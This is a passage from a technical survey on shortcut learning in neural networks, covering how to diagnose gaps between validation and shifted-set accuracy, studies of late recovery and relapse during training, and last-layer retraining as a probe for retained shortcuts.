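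Early in training, the gap can be much larger. Many models begin by predicting the most common class for every input, which here would give 90% accuracy on the validation set and 50% on the shifted set. The gap would then shrink from 40 points to 10 as the model learned to recognise the disease. Someone looking only at overall accuracy could mistake this for recovery from a shortcut. Plotting each class's accuracy separately, or using balanced accuracy, removes this effect.

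### Evaluation faults

Sometimes a measurement error makes a sound model look faulty. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) describes several such errors in a reproduction of LeWorldModel, a network that learns to predict how a simulated scene will change. In three of the four training runs, the validation loss fluctuated without any trend, and Singh concluded that the network wasn't learning. The training loss in the same log files was flat or falling.

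The cause was batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. A batch-normalisation layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch in training mode, but switches to running averages stored during training when in evaluation mode. In Singh's networks, one layer's stored variance was so small that dividing by its square root amplified any mismatch between the stored averages and the current signals about 70 to 140 times.

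Singh found this by scoring one checkpoint in both modes on both kinds of data:

| Loss | Evaluation mode | Training mode |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | 4.6034 | 0.0151 |
| Training data | 4.5525 | 0.0149 |

The loss depended almost entirely on the mode, whereas poor generalisation would have made it depend on the data. Recomputing the averages from 100 to 200 training batches, without changing any weights, lowered the held-out loss in evaluation mode to 0.0086. These results are losses from single seeds, but the same test works for accuracy. It involves scoring the validation set and the shifted set in both modes and checking whether the gap depends on the mode or the data. The batches for recomputing the averages should come from the training data, because using shifted examples would adapt the model to the test set.

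This fault can also look like re-synchronisation. In one run, a bug made the learning rate fall and then rise again. At the lowest learning rate, the weights had almost stopped changing, so the stored averages caught up and the difference between the modes vanished. The difference grew to a factor of 186 as the learning rate rose again. Many training schedules end with a very low learning rate, so a gap caused by outdated averages may close near the end of training for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned.

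Differences in preprocessing are more common and can be just as damaging. When Singh ran the original researchers' network on images with the wrong pixel scaling, its prediction error was twelve times as large. Singh also tested a network in a low-resolution copy of the simulated rooms that looked almost identical to the original. In the network's internal representation, the copied images were about 25 times as far from the training images as the training images were from each other, and the network performed worse than random actions.

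Editing or re-rendering images to build a shifted set can itself lower accuracy. To check for this, researchers can put the validation images through the same process without changing the shortcut. If accuracy is lower on these copies than on the originals, the process causes at least part of the gap.

### A control run without the shortcut

The strongest single control is to train the same architecture on data in which the shortcut carries no information, then score it on the same two sets. This model has no reason to use the shortcut, so its gap estimates how much harder the shifted set is for other reasons, including label errors and class proportions. The excess gap is

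$$E = G_{\text{model}} - G_{\text{control}}.$$

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* tests models on medical data with artificial correlations, using a model trained without them as its reference. When the correlation was extreme, ordinary training did worse than chance on a test set where the correlation was reversed. Methods meant to improve performance on new distributions did better, but remained well below the reference model. The reference model's performance shows that the reversed test set was not simply too hard.

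The control is only as good as its match to the main run:

- It is usually better to randomise the shortcut than to remove it. A model that has never seen a coloured line or a noise pattern may do badly on the shifted set just because the images look unfamiliar.
- Both runs need the same number of examples and the same class proportions. Balancing Waterbirds by discarding images would leave 56 of each of the four combinations, or 224 of about 4,800. A fair comparison would then require a second model trained on 224 images with the original correlation.
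- The gap from difficulty depends on how skilled the model is, and the shortcut makes the main model's skill at the intended task hard to judge. A cautious developer can subtract the largest gap that the control shows at any checkpoint instead of its final gap.
- Both runs need several seeds, for the reasons given in the previous section.

Subtracting the control gap can also hide the effect of a shortcut that both models use. This can happen if the training data contain a second shortcut that fails in the shifted set. A large gap in the control run therefore needs its own explanation.

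With natural data, there may be no known way to remove the shortcut, so developers have to settle for a less direct comparison. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks with real changes between training and test data, calls measuring the drop from such a change "a crucial but subtle question". It compares accuracy on the shifted data with accuracy in a suitable setting without the shift. Practical constraints often ruled out the ideal setting, so *WILDS* uses a setting chosen separately for each dataset.

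### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a bird classifier and suspects that it uses the background as a shortcut. Half of the birds belong to each class. The correlation strength between background and class is 95% in the validation set and 50% in the shifted set.

| Measurement | Validation accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.0% | 64.1% | 31.9 |
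| Retrained after keeping photographs of the same bird together | 94.0% | 64.1% | 29.9 |
| Same model after correcting wrong labels in the shifted set | 94.0% | 66.0% | 28.0 |
| Control trained with random backgrounds | 90.0% | 84.0% | 6.0 |

Leakage accounted for 2 points of the gap, and wrong labels on 6% of the shifted set accounted for another 1.9. The control shows that the shifted photographs are also somewhat harder, which accounts for 6 points and leaves an excess gap of 22 points.

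The gap identity says to divide the 22 points by 0.45, the difference in correlation strength. The result is a difference in accuracy of about 49 points between shortcut-consistent and shortcut-conflicting birds. The original gap would have given 71 points, so the developer would have been right that the model used the shortcut but would have greatly overestimated how much it relied on it. If the control's gap had reached 9 points midway through training, the cautious version of the subtraction would have left 19 points, which gives a difference in accuracy of about 42 points.

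Suppose the developer ran five seeds of each model, and the gap had a standard deviation of 4 points for the main model and 1 point for the control. Seed variation would give the excess gap a standard error of about 1.8 points, which is far too small to explain an excess of 22 points.

If the developer has recorded the backgrounds, they can run a check using only the shifted set. The main model might score 90.4% on consistent birds and 41.6% on conflicting ones, again a difference of 49 points, while the control scores 84% on both. Leakage into the validation set or model selection on that set can't produce this difference, because both numbers come from the shifted set. Random label errors and preprocessing faults would normally affect both groups of birds.

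| Cause | Typical sign | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Accuracy is much lower on conflicting examples than on consistent ones, sometimes below chance | Train without the shortcut and compare the gaps |
| Leakage | Accuracy also drops on new groups from the training distribution | Split by patient, scene or recording, and search for near-duplicates |
| Repeated selection | The chosen checkpoint stands out from its neighbours, usually by less than a point on large sets | Choose on half the examples and score on the other half |
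| Harder test set | Accuracy falls on consistent and conflicting examples alike, and the gap shrinks as accuracy nears 100% | Score a model trained without the shortcut on both sets |
| Label errors in one set | Accuracy on that set levels off too low, which makes the gap negative if it is the validation set | Relabel a random sample from each set |
| Changed class proportions | The gap is often largest at the start and disappears within each class | Compare the accuracy of each class |
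| Outdated normalisation averages | The gap changes with the evaluation mode and the learning rate | Score in both modes and recompute the averages |
| Different preprocessing | Accuracy falls even when the shortcut is unchanged | Send validation examples through the same process |

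## Training runs in which the curves part and meet again

A gap that remains after these controls may still close later in training. Chou and Hoang followed this process in more than 2,000 small training runs, varying the correlation strength, the model size and the shortcut. Some models relied on the shortcut for thousands of epochs before learning the true rule, some never learned it, and some learned it and then lost it.

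### The sum-parity task

In their main task, the model classifies the sum of five integers from 0 to 19 as odd or even. The shortcut is the parity of the largest integer. For the list 3, 8, 12, 5, 1, the sum is 29, which is odd, but the largest integer is even, so the example is shortcut-conflicting. The shortcut requires finding only the largest integer, whereas the true rule depends on all five. An approximate sum is also not enough, because changing any integer by one reverses the label.

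The models were transformers with one or two layers and one or two attention heads per layer. An attention head selects which input positions to take information from. Chou and Hoang trained the models on 16,384 examples for 15,000 epochs, with 30 seeds for each combination of model and correlation strength.

Because their "val" set is entirely shortcut-consistent and their "adv" set entirely shortcut-conflicting, their two curves show $a$ and $b$ from the gap identity.

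They counted a run as successful if the model classified all 2,048 conflicting examples correctly at one or more logged checkpoints, even if its accuracy later fell. The table shows the number of successful runs out of 30.

| Layers | Heads per layer | Correlation strength 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 13 | 23 |

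The largest models never succeeded when the shortcut was uninformative, but succeeded in 23 of 30 runs when it was right 90% of the time. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% Wilson intervals for the two success rates are 0–11% and 59–88%. The smallest models showed the opposite trend, falling from 10 successes to none.

At a correlation strength of 90%, the two-layer models first reached near-perfect accuracy on consistent examples, while their accuracy on conflicting ones fell towards zero. Accuracy on conflicting examples began to recover after a few hundred epochs in some runs and after more than 10,000 in others, and the recovery could be sudden or gradual. Accuracy on consistent examples stayed high apart from short dips and averaged about 99% at the end of training, so the gap did not close merely because the models got worse. In the one-layer, one-head models,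 accuracy on conflicting examples did not exceed 3% in any run.

Recovery was often temporary under stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With weight decay raised from 0.1 to 0.4 and a correlation strength of 90%, Chou and Hoang found that 21 of the 30 largest models still reached 100% accuracy on conflicting examples. But 15 of those went back to relying almost completely on the shortcut, and only six kept the true rule.

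The effect of correlation strength also appeared with other shortcuts. When the shortcut was the parity of the first integer, the largest models succeeded in 0, 20 and 23 of 30 runs at the three strengths. In two further tasks, the label was the sum's remainder after division by three, so an uninformative shortcut would be right a third of the time. With the first integer's remainder as the shortcut, the largest models succeeded in 28 runs at a strength of 15%, none at 33% and 27 at 50%, so a shortcut that was right less often than chance helped about as much as one that was right more often.

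The effect of depth was less consistent. When the shortcut was the largest integer's remainder, a one-layer, one-head model succeeded in 15 of 30 runs at a correlation strength of 50%, while no two-layer configuration succeeded in more than eight runs at any strength. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for this reversal. Balanced data were not always an obstacle. In an easier version of the parity task, with integers from 0 to 10, the largest models succeeded with all ten seeds at every correlation strength, including 50%.

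### Gradient amplification

Chou and Hoang propose that the shortcut helps because, once the model learns it, the gradients from consistent examples almost vanish, as in the XOR model, while those from conflicting examples stay large. They argue that if the model has enough capacity, the minority of conflicting examples eventually dominates training and pushes the model towards the true rule. With balanced data, the model never learns the shortcut well enough for this to happen.

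We can estimate how large the effect could be from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the model's output, which for each example is proportional to the probability the model assigns to wrong answers. Suppose a model uses only the shortcut, which is right 90% of the time. Its loss is lowest when it assigns the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.9. The gradient then has size 0.1 for each consistent example and 0.9 for each conflicting example. Chou and Hoang describe this 9:1 ratio of conflicting to consistent gradients as a floor. For a correlation strength of $r$, the ratio is $r/(1-r)$.

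Each minority example pulls nine times as hard as a consistent one, but there are nine times as many consistent examples, so the two groups pull equally hard in total. The minority's share of the pull has risen from a tenth to a half, which is not enough to dominate. The total has also shrunk, with 100 examples pulling with a combined strength of 18, compared with 50 for a model that guesses on balanced data. LaBonte and Muthukumar found this suppression effect in the XOR model, where the shortcut delays learning of the task. The outcomes may differ because of the optimiser. Chou and Hoang used AdamW, which adjusts the size of each weight's steps to its recent gradients, so smaller gradients need not mean slower learning. LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed plain gradient descent.

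The measured ratios fit this calculation well for the models that kept using the shortcut. Chou and Hoang compared the gradients on equal numbers of conflicting and consistent examples at the end of training. At a correlation strength of 90%, the average ratio was 8.8 for one-layer models with one head and 10.6 for those with two. The two-layer models had higher ratios, 26.7 with one head (median 12.1) and 16.8 with two. Most of the two-layer models had already recovered by then, so the higher ratios could be a result of recovery rather than its cause. Chou and Hoang suggest that the network's reorganisation further suppresses the gradients from consistent examples.

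Chou and Hoang also measured whether the two groups' gradients pointed in opposite directions, using the cosine of the angle between them. Among the largest models at a strength of 90%, the cosine averaged 0.10 at the end of successful runs and −0.65 at the end of the others. At a strength of 50%, the conflict disappeared in 28 of 30 runs but none of them succeeded, so an end to the conflict is not enough for a run to succeed. Chou and Hoang say that their evidence is correlational and that they have not intervened on the gradients to test the mechanism.

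Their tasks with three possible answers are harder to reconcile with the account. At a correlation strength of 50%, a model that knows only the shortcut can give its answer a probability of just 0.5, so the consistent examples still produce large gradients. At 15%, the shortcut makes one answer unlikely and leaves the other two about equally likely. The shortcut alone can't make the model confident in either case, but about 90% of the largest models succeeded at both strengths when the shortcut was the first integer's remainder.

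*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* gives some theoretical support, using a simplified model of training in which learning always slows down on consistent examples but can speed up on a conflicting example if the shortcut is strong enough relative to the core feature. Still, a large gradient on an example does not determine what the network learns from it. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that networks can memorise conflicting training examples using a small number of neurons. They then reach high accuracy on those examples but stay poor on new conflicting ones. The gradients vanish for both consistent and conflicting training examples, and the gap remains.

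### The shortcut as a first step

Another explanation is that the network learns something from the shortcut that it needs for the task. To use the parity of the largest integer, it has to learn which integers are odd, and it needs the same information to work out the parity of the sum. This information is hard to learn from balanced data because no single integer predicts the label. But at a correlation strength of 90%, a 19 anywhere in the list predicts an odd sum with about 90% accuracy, because 19 is the largest integer in any list that contains it.

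Chou and Hoang's own measurements fit this explanation. They calculated how closely an attention head's output for each integer matched whether the integer was odd or even. The highest possible value was 0.867. In the largest models trained at a strength of 90%, the value was already 0.80 when the shortcut was at its strongest, compared with only 0.29 in those trained at 50%.

*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) tested a similar idea by changing the training data. The transformers learned to predict rows of 20 binary cells, where each new cell is the XOR of its two neighbours in the previous row. If zeros and ones are equally common, knowing only one neighbour doesn't help predict the new cell. But if 70% of the cells are ones, guessing the opposite of one neighbour is right about 70% of the time.

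So and colleagues trained some models only on starting rows with 13 to 15 ones, then tested all of them on ordinary random rows. With large training sets, the models trained on the biased rows needed far fewer updates to reach 98% accuracy on the ordinary rows. The rule was the same for all models, so the bias had made it easier to learn. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) describes the theory behind such effects, in which biased inputs turn a parity rule into a staircase of simpler patterns that a network can learn one after another.

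These partial clues may not be the whole explanation. *Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) attributes faster learning on small, repeated datasets to chance biases that help the layers grow at appropriate rates. Liu and colleagues still saw the speedup on parity tasks after removing input biases and any link between single inputs and the label, according to So and colleagues.

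An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations of Chou and Hoang's result by using a different shortcut, an extra symbol that gives the answer 90% of the time. The network would become just as confident on consistent examples, so gradient amplification should work equally well, but the network would learn nothing about odd and even numbers from the symbol. If the recoveries disappeared, the shortcut's value as a first step would be the better explanation.

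### The norm-based account

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, explain late recovery by the size of the weights. They measure it by the squared norm $V$, the sum of the squares of all the weights. Suppose a network can fit its training data using either the shortcut or the core feature, and the shortcut requires larger weights. Once the network has fitted the data using the shortcut, the gradient of the loss is close to zero, and weight decay is the main influence left. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the squared norm shrinks by roughly the same fraction at each step:

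$$V_{t+1} \approx (1-\eta\lambda)\,V_t.$$

The number of steps until it falls from the shortcut's value, $V_{\text{sc}}$, to the value for the core feature, $V_{\text{core}}$, is then

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\log\frac{V_{\text{sc}}}{V_{\text{core}}},$$

up to a constant factor. If the learning rate is 0.001, the weight decay 0.1 and the ratio of the norms ten, this gives about 23,000 steps. Doubling the weight decay should halve the delay. The theory also predicts that a network with very weak weight decay will keep the shortcut, and that one with very strong weight decay will learn little of anything.

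Truong and Truong tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with coloured borders. Each of the ten classes had its own border colour, which appeared on a fixed share of that class's training images. The rest had a randomly chosen wrong colour. They trained a small convolutional network for 200 epochs and measured its accuracy on images without borders.

| Correlation strength | Accuracy on clean images |
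|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

With a perfect shortcut, the network did not recover at all and did no better than guessing among ten classes. This is the only one of the four settings in which the shortcut alone can fit all the training data, as the theory assumes. The accuracies are from the end of training, so they do not show whether a gap had opened and closed.

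On CIFAR-10, the delay did not scale with $1/\lambda$ as predicted, and Truong and Truong report a correlation of −0.43 for this test. The theory also predicts that moderate weight decay should do best, but the small network's accuracies do not match this well. At a correlation strength of 95%, it scored 58–69% on clean images with weak weight decay, 55–58% with moderate and 26–44% with strong. Moderate weight decay did best in a larger network, ResNet-18, but those comparisons used a single seed.

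The ResNet-18 runs also showed that a falling norm does not guarantee recovery. The squared norm fell by about two thirds from its peak with both batch normalisation and group normalisation, two methods of normalising the signals inside the network. Accuracy on clean images was 78.1% with batch normalisation but only 50.5% with group normalisation.

The argument has a more basic inconsistency. The theorem relies on a definition in which the shortcut has the larger norm, but in a later remark, networks find the shortcut first because it has the smaller norm. The shortcut also has the smaller norm in the discussion of large language models. If that were the case, weight decay would favour the shortcut, and the formula would give a negative delay.

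On more natural data, weight decay did not stop the networks from using the shortcut. In Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background stayed between about 7% and 9% at every level of weight decay. In photographs of faces, where hair colour was the shortcut for recognising a smile, accuracy on the worst combination fell slightly, from 89.1% to 87.0%, as weight decay increased. Truong and Truong respond that their theory gives reliable predictions only when the two solutions have clearly different norms, which they do not on these datasets. That may be true, but the theory is less useful if no one can check this condition before training.

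The relapses in Chou and Hoang's models are also evidence against weight norm as a general explanation. If the true rule had the smaller norm, stronger weight decay should have helped the models keep it, but most of them lost it again.

### Why stronger correlation helps in one study and hurts in the other

The two studies test different ranges of shortcut strength. Chou and Hoang compare an informative shortcut with an uninformative one. Truong and Truong have ten classes, so an uninformative border would match the class only 10% of the time, and even their weakest setting, 50%, gives the network a strong shortcut. Their strongest setting is 100%, where the border matches the class in every training image. Chou and Hoang stop at 90%, which leaves about 1,640 conflicting examples in the training set.

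The success rate could therefore rise as the shortcut becomes informative and fall again as the conflicting examples disappear. Some of the one-layer, one-head models followed this pattern. With the first integer's parity as the shortcut, they succeeded in 1, 7 and 2 of 30 runs at strengths of 50%, 70% and 90%. With the smaller range of integers, they succeeded in 5, 8 and 1 of 10. These are too few runs to establish the pattern with confidence, but running the largest models at 95%, 99% and 100% would test it directly.

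The core features also differ in how easily a network can learn them without a shortcut. A network can start to recognise an aeroplane from its colours and edges and improve from there, so a border mostly removes the need to learn what aeroplanes look like. A network can't make this kind of partial progress on sum parity when the data is balanced. A shortcut can help it learn sum parity because the shortcut also involves odd and even numbers, whereas the colour of a border doesn't help it learn to recognise aeroplanes.

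Chou and Hoang's results suggest that developers should not strengthen a shortcut in the hope of a late recovery. Even in their best setting, seven of 30 models never succeeded, and imbalance helped on tasks that the same models rarely or never learned from balanced data. Chou and Hoang also did not test reweighting or other methods of reducing shortcut use, so their results do not show whether imbalance works better.

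### Longer fine-tuning

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) had already reported late improvements of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on the same kind of sentence pairs as McCoy and colleagues and tested it on HANS, a shifted test set on which the shared-words shortcut fails. Validation accuracy levelled off after about three epochs, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth.

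The curves came closer together but did not meet. In an earlier study with shorter fine-tuning, BERT scored 84.0% on the validation set and 53.8% on HANS, where guessing gives about 50%. After longer fine-tuning, it scored 84.5% and 62.5%, narrowing the gap from about 30 points to 22.

Tu and colleagues traced the improvement to a small number of conflicting training examples. Of the 393,000 training pairs, 727 had a second sentence that used only words from the first but was not implied by it. The model took more than 15 epochs to fit non-implied pairs in which most of the words overlapped. When the researchers removed the non-implied pairs with the most overlap from the training data, accuracy on HANS dropped, eventually to near chance for most of the pretrained models. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. This experiment is stronger evidence than the gradient ratios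 that the conflicting examples matter, but it does not show that amplification is the reason.

Detecting whether two questions meant the same thing was a harder task. Models could rely on whether the questions contained the same words, and the 247 training pairs that broke this rule were too few to prevent this. Even after longer fine-tuning, BERT scored only 36.1% on a test set designed to break the rule. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on such pairs, accuracy rose slowly, whereas models trained directly on HANS quickly reached 100%.

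### Late hierarchical generalisation

*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty et al., 2023) reports a much larger recovery on a grammar task in which models had to turn statements into questions. For "The boy who can swim will sing", the correct question begins with "will", the auxiliary verb of the main clause. A simpler rule is to move the first auxiliary, which would give "Can the boy who swim will sing?" In every training question, the first auxiliary was also the main clause's auxiliary, so the shortcut always gave the right answer (a correlation strength of 100%).

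The researchers trained transformers with two to ten layers for 300,000 steps, using ten seeds for each depth. At the best depth, the models' average accuracy on conflicting sentences was below 40% when validation accuracy stopped improving and rose to almost 90% by the end of training. On a second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, it rose from below 50% to almost 80%. Earlier studies stopped training much sooner and concluded that transformers could not learn these rules.

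Models of intermediate depth did best. The deepest and shallowest models rarely or never recovered, which is another reason to doubt that more capacity always helps. Weight norms grew in all the models and did not predict which depth would succeed.

These recoveries are hard to explain from the training questions alone, because none of them conflicted with the shortcut. The other half of the training examples belonged to a task in which the model copied a statement, and some of those statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, like the sentence about the boy. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) removed such sentences from the copying examples, and none of the 50 models, each trained with a different seed, learned the correct rule. When the copying examples consisted only of such sentences, most models learned it.

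The training objective also mattered. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives on five grammar tasks, and only language modelling consistently led to the correct rule. Language modelling trains the network to predict every word, including those in the original statement. Several of the other objectives scored only the network's answer, which provided less training signal about how sentences are built. The correlation strength of the labelled task can therefore understate how much information the training data contain about the core feature.

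Qin and colleagues also found that in some runs, accuracy on conflicting sentences swung up and down throughout training, although validation accuracy was always stable. They measured this instability as the average change between checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps. All the stable runs ended near 0% or 100% accuracy on the conflicting sentences, while the unstable ones often ended in between. Instability was most common when the copying examples mixed sentences that favoured each rule, or when they contained about 5 to 20 different sentence structures. With at least 50 structures, training reliably settled on the correct rule if the sentences favoured it.

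They conclude that late recovery comes from competition between parts of the training data. When all the data favour one rule, the model learns that rule without a long delay. This explanation fits the grammar tasks well, but is less clearly applicable to Chou and Hoang's results, where every training example fits the true rule and most, but not all, also fit the shortcut.

### A general strategy that appears and fades

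In the cases so far, models learned the shortcut first, but *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) describes models that learned a general strategy and then replaced it with one that worked only on the training distribution.

The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of symbols from a fixed set of Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten symbols and its own table of probabilities, and the model had to predict the next symbol without a label showing which chain had produced the sequence. They then tested it on sequences from the training chains and from new ones.

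The general strategy is to count. If symbol $i$ has appeared $n_i$ times so far and symbol $j$ has followed it $n_{ij}$ times, the model can estimate the probability that $j$ will come next as

$$\frac{1+n_{ij}}{10+n_i}.$$

For example, if $i$ has appeared 20 times and $j$ has followed it nine times, the estimate is one third. This is in-context learning, because the model infers the pattern from the current sequence. It works equally well on new chains.

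The alternative is to memorise the training chains, work out which of them probably produced the sequence, and use their stored probabilities. On a training chain, this soon beats counting, because the stored probabilities are more precise than estimates from a short sequence. On a new chain, it gives the probabilities of the wrong chains. If the intended task is to predict any chain, relying on memorised training chains is therefore a shortcut.

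With 128 training chains, the model's error dropped on both training and new chains after about 600 steps. The error then rose again on new chains but not on training chains. Park and colleagues fitted each checkpoint's predictions as a mixture of four strategies and found that the model was gradually relying less on counting and more on memorised chains. They fitted the mixture only on sequences from the training distribution, but it also predicted the changes in error on new chains.

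Larger models were more likely to memorise. When the researchers made the model four times as wide, the counting strategy took 1,024 training chains to appear, 16 times as many as before. Using only two possible symbols made the probability tables easier to memorise, and the strategy almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains.

Competition may only partly explain why such a strategy comes and goes. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies another task that models can solve either from the context or from information stored in their weights. In-context learning appeared and later gave way to a strategy that combined the two. The paper concludes that the strategies also help each other develop, so the one that eventually replaces the other can first help it appear. This resembles the idea that a shortcut can be a first step towards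 the true rule.

### Persistent gap, recovery and relapse

These cases suggest three basic shapes for the curves. In a persistent gap, accuracy on consistent examples is high and accuracy on conflicting ones stays low throughout training. In a recovery, accuracy on conflicting examples rises and stays high without a lasting drop in accuracy on consistent ones. In a relapse, accuracy on conflicting examples rises and then falls. Qin and colleagues' unstable runs can be read as repeated recoveries and relapses, and BERT's improvement on HANS as an incomplete recovery.

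Whether a gap counts as persistent depends on the length of the run. If Chou and Hoang had stopped after 5,000 epochs, they would have classified some gaps that later closed as persistent. A gap counts as a relapse only if it follows a recovery, so gaps that first open late in training, as in many of Monin's runs, are not relapses.

A single success rate can hide whether recovered runs later relapsed, as it does for the largest models with stronger weight decay. It is better to report separate counts of lasting recoveries, relapses and runs that never recovered, along with the epoch when each recovery began and how long training continued afterwards.

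Validation accuracy can help explain a relapse. Park and colleagues' models switched away from the general strategy because the alternative fitted the training distribution better, so performance on that distribution did not suffer. In Chou and Hoang's task, the true rule is always right and the shortcut is right only 90% of the time. A model that returned to the shortcut would lose about 10 points on a proper validation set, so a better fit cannot explain the relapses. Instability during training is a more likely cause, especially since the relapses were common under strong weight decay.

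## Testing what the model has learned once the curves meet

If a gap closes and stays closed while accuracy on consistent examples remains high, breaking this shortcut no longer lowers the model's accuracy on this test set. The curves alone don't show that the shortcut is gone from the network, that the model has learned the intended rule, that it uses no other shortcut, or that the change will last.

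The shortcut can affect the model's answers on this test set even when the two accuracies are equal, because the gap between them measures only the net change. Suppose the validation set and the shifted set contain the same 2,000 birds on different backgrounds, and a model scores 90% on both. The background could still change the model's answer for as many as 400 birds, if 200 answers went from right to wrong and 200 from wrong to right.

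The claim that a model uses no other shortcut is too broad to test. Li and colleagues, who modelled training on Colored-MNIST as an evolutionary game, prove that if a task has a core feature, any model with an accuracy strictly between 0% and 100% has some shortcut. But for a binary task, their definition counts any two-valued function of the input as a feature, including the model's own output, so the theorem shows little more than that the model makes mistakes. In practice, developers can rule out only shortcuts that they can name or that a new test set happens to break.

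### Shortcuts that stay in the network

Qiu and colleagues built artificial data in which they could control how hard the shortcut and the core feature were to compute. Each input is a list of numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature is a function of one part of the list and always gives the label. The shortcut is a usually simpler function of another part and gives the label in a fraction $p$ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

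In one version, both functions are parities, which multiply all the numbers in their part of the list. The shortcut uses four numbers and the core feature uses ten. As in the sum-parity task with balanced data, a network can't make partial progress on parities. The other version uses staircase functions, which depend on whether $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots$ is negative. Here $x_1$ alone gives some information, and a network can improve its guess one number at a time.

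The main experiments used a two-layer network with 100 neurons and, as in the XOR model, fresh examples at every step. The network learned the core feature later when the shortcut was simpler or the correlation stronger, and even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused some delay. Correlation strength made little difference up to about 80%, but beyond that the delay grew sharply. Even at 99%, the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly.

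Part of the delay comes from the suppression effect described earlier. Once the network has learned the shortcut as well as it can, the gradient towards the core feature falls to a fraction $4p(1-p)$ of what it would be without a correlation. This fraction is 36% at $p = 0.9$, as in the estimate for Chou and Hoang's models, and 4% at $p = 0.99$.

With parities, the network learned the shortcut first and the core feature later, but with staircases it learned both at the same time, so there was no period in which it had learned only the shortcut. This matters for methods like Just Train Twice, which treat an early model's mistakes as a list of the shortcut-conflicting examples. On a difficult staircase task, and on domino images with cats and dogs as the core feature and trucks and cars as the shortcut, that list matched the real conflicting examples poorly at every checkpoint.

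To find out what the network still represented, Qiu and colleagues froze everything except the last layer and refitted that layer to predict the shortcut, using data in which the shortcut and the label were unrelated. When the training correlation was strong, the refitted layer could still predict the shortcut long after the network had learned the core feature. The neurons that computed the shortcut also kept large weights, even with regularisation. When the correlation strength was about 60%, the network's representation of the shortcut faded as it learned the core feature.

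Their theory treats the output as the sum of a core part of size $\gamma_c$ and a shortcut part of size $\gamma_s$. The two parts add up on consistent examples and oppose each other on conflicting ones, so the average loss is

$$L = -p\log\phi(\gamma_c+\gamma_s) - (1-p)\log\phi(\gamma_c-\gamma_s),$$

where $\phi(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns an output into a probability. For $p = 0.9$ and $\gamma_c = 5$, the loss is lowest at $\gamma_s \approx 1.1$. The network then gives the correct answer a probability of 99.8% on consistent examples and 98.0% on conflicting ones. It classifies every example correctly and has no gap, yet the shortcut still affects every output.

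Qiu and colleagues write that $\gamma_s$ goes to zero as $\gamma_c$ grows without limit. Minimising the loss instead gives a limit of $\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, half the value that $\gamma_s$ had before the network learned the core feature. In this model, then, minimising the loss on correlated data never removes the shortcut completely. At $p = 0.6$ the limit is only 0.2, which fits the fading they observed.

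Retention may also depend on the learning rate. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) tracked neurons in networks trained on Colored-MNIST. Almost all neurons that responded mainly to the class continued to do so, but those that responded mainly to the shortcut were less stable. At a learning rate of 0.1, a single large update could undo a neuron's growing use of the shortcut, presumably because the network had misclassified some conflicting examples. Qiu and colleagues used a rate of 0.0001 on their artificial data, but the two studies also used different networks and data, so the learning rate is only one possible reason for the disagreement.

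### Last-layer retraining

Qiu and colleagues' refitting is a form of last-layer retraining. Developers train a network as usual, discard its last layer, and fit a new one on held-out examples while keeping the other layers fixed. The last layer only computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. Refitting it therefore shows how well those features can predict the label, which can be better than the original outputs suggest.

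Qiu and colleagues measured the average last-layer weights of the two groups of neurons on the parity task:

| Last layer | Core neurons | Shortcut neurons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As originally trained | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.6 |
| Refitted on data with the original correlation | 0.57 | 0.16 | 3.6 |
| Refitted on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 57 |

Refitting on balanced data almost removed the shortcut from the output, although the neurons that computed it were unchanged. The two groups of neurons also seem to be roughly separate for images. On Waterbirds, predicting the bird relied on 135 neurons in the last hidden layer and predicting the background relied on 72, but only six neurons were in both groups.

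The middle row of the table is surprising because the new last layer was trained on data with the same correlation as the old one, yet relied less on the shortcut. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, examined this kind of result on four standard image and text datasets. They first suspected that held-out data helped because the network had not yet fitted them, but their experiments did not support this. Last-layer retraining improved worst-group accuracy mainly when the held-out set had better group balance than the training set, and gave no improvement when the balance was the same. Anyone using last-layer retraining as a probe should therefore use balanced data.

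If retraining a model's last layer on balanced data greatly improves its accuracy on new conflicting examples, the old last layer was still relying on the shortcut. Retraining should not help this much after a real recovery, so a large improvement would suggest that the original shifted set had not properly broken the shortcut.

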